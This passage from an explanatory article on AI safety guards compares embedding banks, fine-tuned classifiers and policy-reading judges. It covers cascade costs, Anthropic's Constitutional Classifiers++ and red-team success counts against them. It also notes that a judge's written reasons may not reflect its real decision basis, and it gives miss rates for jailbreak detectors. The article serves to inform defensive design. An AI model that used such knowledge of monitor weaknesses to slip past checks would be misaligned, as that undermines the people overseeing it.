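A judge's written reasons are more informative, but they may not be the real basis for its decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. Islam and colleagues had two people examine ARBITER's reasoning on 200 prompts, and the reasoning's conclusion agreed with the final label in about 85 per cent of cases. In the rest, a user who appealed a refusal could have received reasons that didn't support it. ARBITER also lists the phrases that made a prompt unsafe, which can be checked by deleting them and seeing whether the guard becomes less confident.

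All three methods need regular work. Changing the embedding model means re-embedding the bank and retraining any classifier that uses the embeddings, although Galinkin and Sablotny point out that retraining a random forest takes far fewer resources than retraining a language model. Fine-tuned guards avoid the embedding problem, but their owners have to keep old training data and retest old threats, as Sangfor does. A judge's owner maintains a policy document and a set of test cases, and has to rerun those cases after any change to the wording or the underlying model, because either can shift decisions that nobody meant to change.

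### Cascades

A provider can combine the methods in a cascade, like the two-stage systems described earlier. If the first check costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost per item is

c₁ + q c₂

Anthropic's newer classifiers use this design. The company's first version checked prompts and answers separately, increased compute by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the prompt classifier with one that checks the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is writing. This increased the compute used by the safeguards by about 50 per cent. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute as the main one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. By the formula, the pair uses 0.33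 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the main classifier on everything, and the small one accounts for 77 per cent of that.

The first check now used most of the compute, so the researchers replaced it with a probe that reuses computation the protected model already performs. The final system uses one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier they started from. If the original 23 per cent is still a fair baseline, the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model (23 × 1.5 / 40). In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of items, or 500 per million, while the lookup in the NVIDIA study would wrongly flag about 31,000 per million.

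The two rates come from different tasks. Anthropic's system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary prompts resemble, while the lookup looks for jailbreaks on any subject. Anthropic also measured protection by paying people to attack the system, not by a miss rate on a fixed collection. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

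Such tests produce few successes, as the earlier stages show. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the first version, 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier and 5 in 569,000 against the two-stage version. At the first version's rate, they would have found about 4 against the single classifier and 11 against the two-stage version. The single classifier's result could therefore be luck, but the two results together suggest a real improvement.

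The first check in a cascade can flag items liberally, because a false alarm only triggers a second check, but it still needs a sensible threshold. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that a standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million items to the second check, which would take 88 hours at one second each. Training with twins and look-alikes reduces this to 74,000 items and 21 hours.

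A violation bank is risky as the only first check, because anything it misses never reaches the second check. It works better alongside a classifier, with items going to the second check if either one flags them. If their errors are independent, the pair's miss rate is the product of their miss rates, and its false positive rate is at most the sum of theirs. The NVIDIA lookup and forest together would then miss 0.1196 × 0.2188, or 2.6 per cent, of jailbreaks and flag at most 4.1 per cent of benign prompts. The real miss rate would be higher, since an unusual jailbreak is likely to get past both. A judge as fast as JEV would need about eight hours to check the roughly 40,000 false alarms from a million prompts, compared with 194 hours to check every prompt.

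In such a system, the bank suits material that recurs in similar form, such as a scam template or a dangerous stunt, and new threats in the hours before a classifier has been trained on them. A trained classifier suits a stable rule with heavy traffic and many labeled examples, provided that the examples include look-alikes that don't break the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a judge that reads the policy when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when labels with explanations matter more than speed. Violations confirmed by the judge can go into the bank the same day and into the classifier's training data for the next round.
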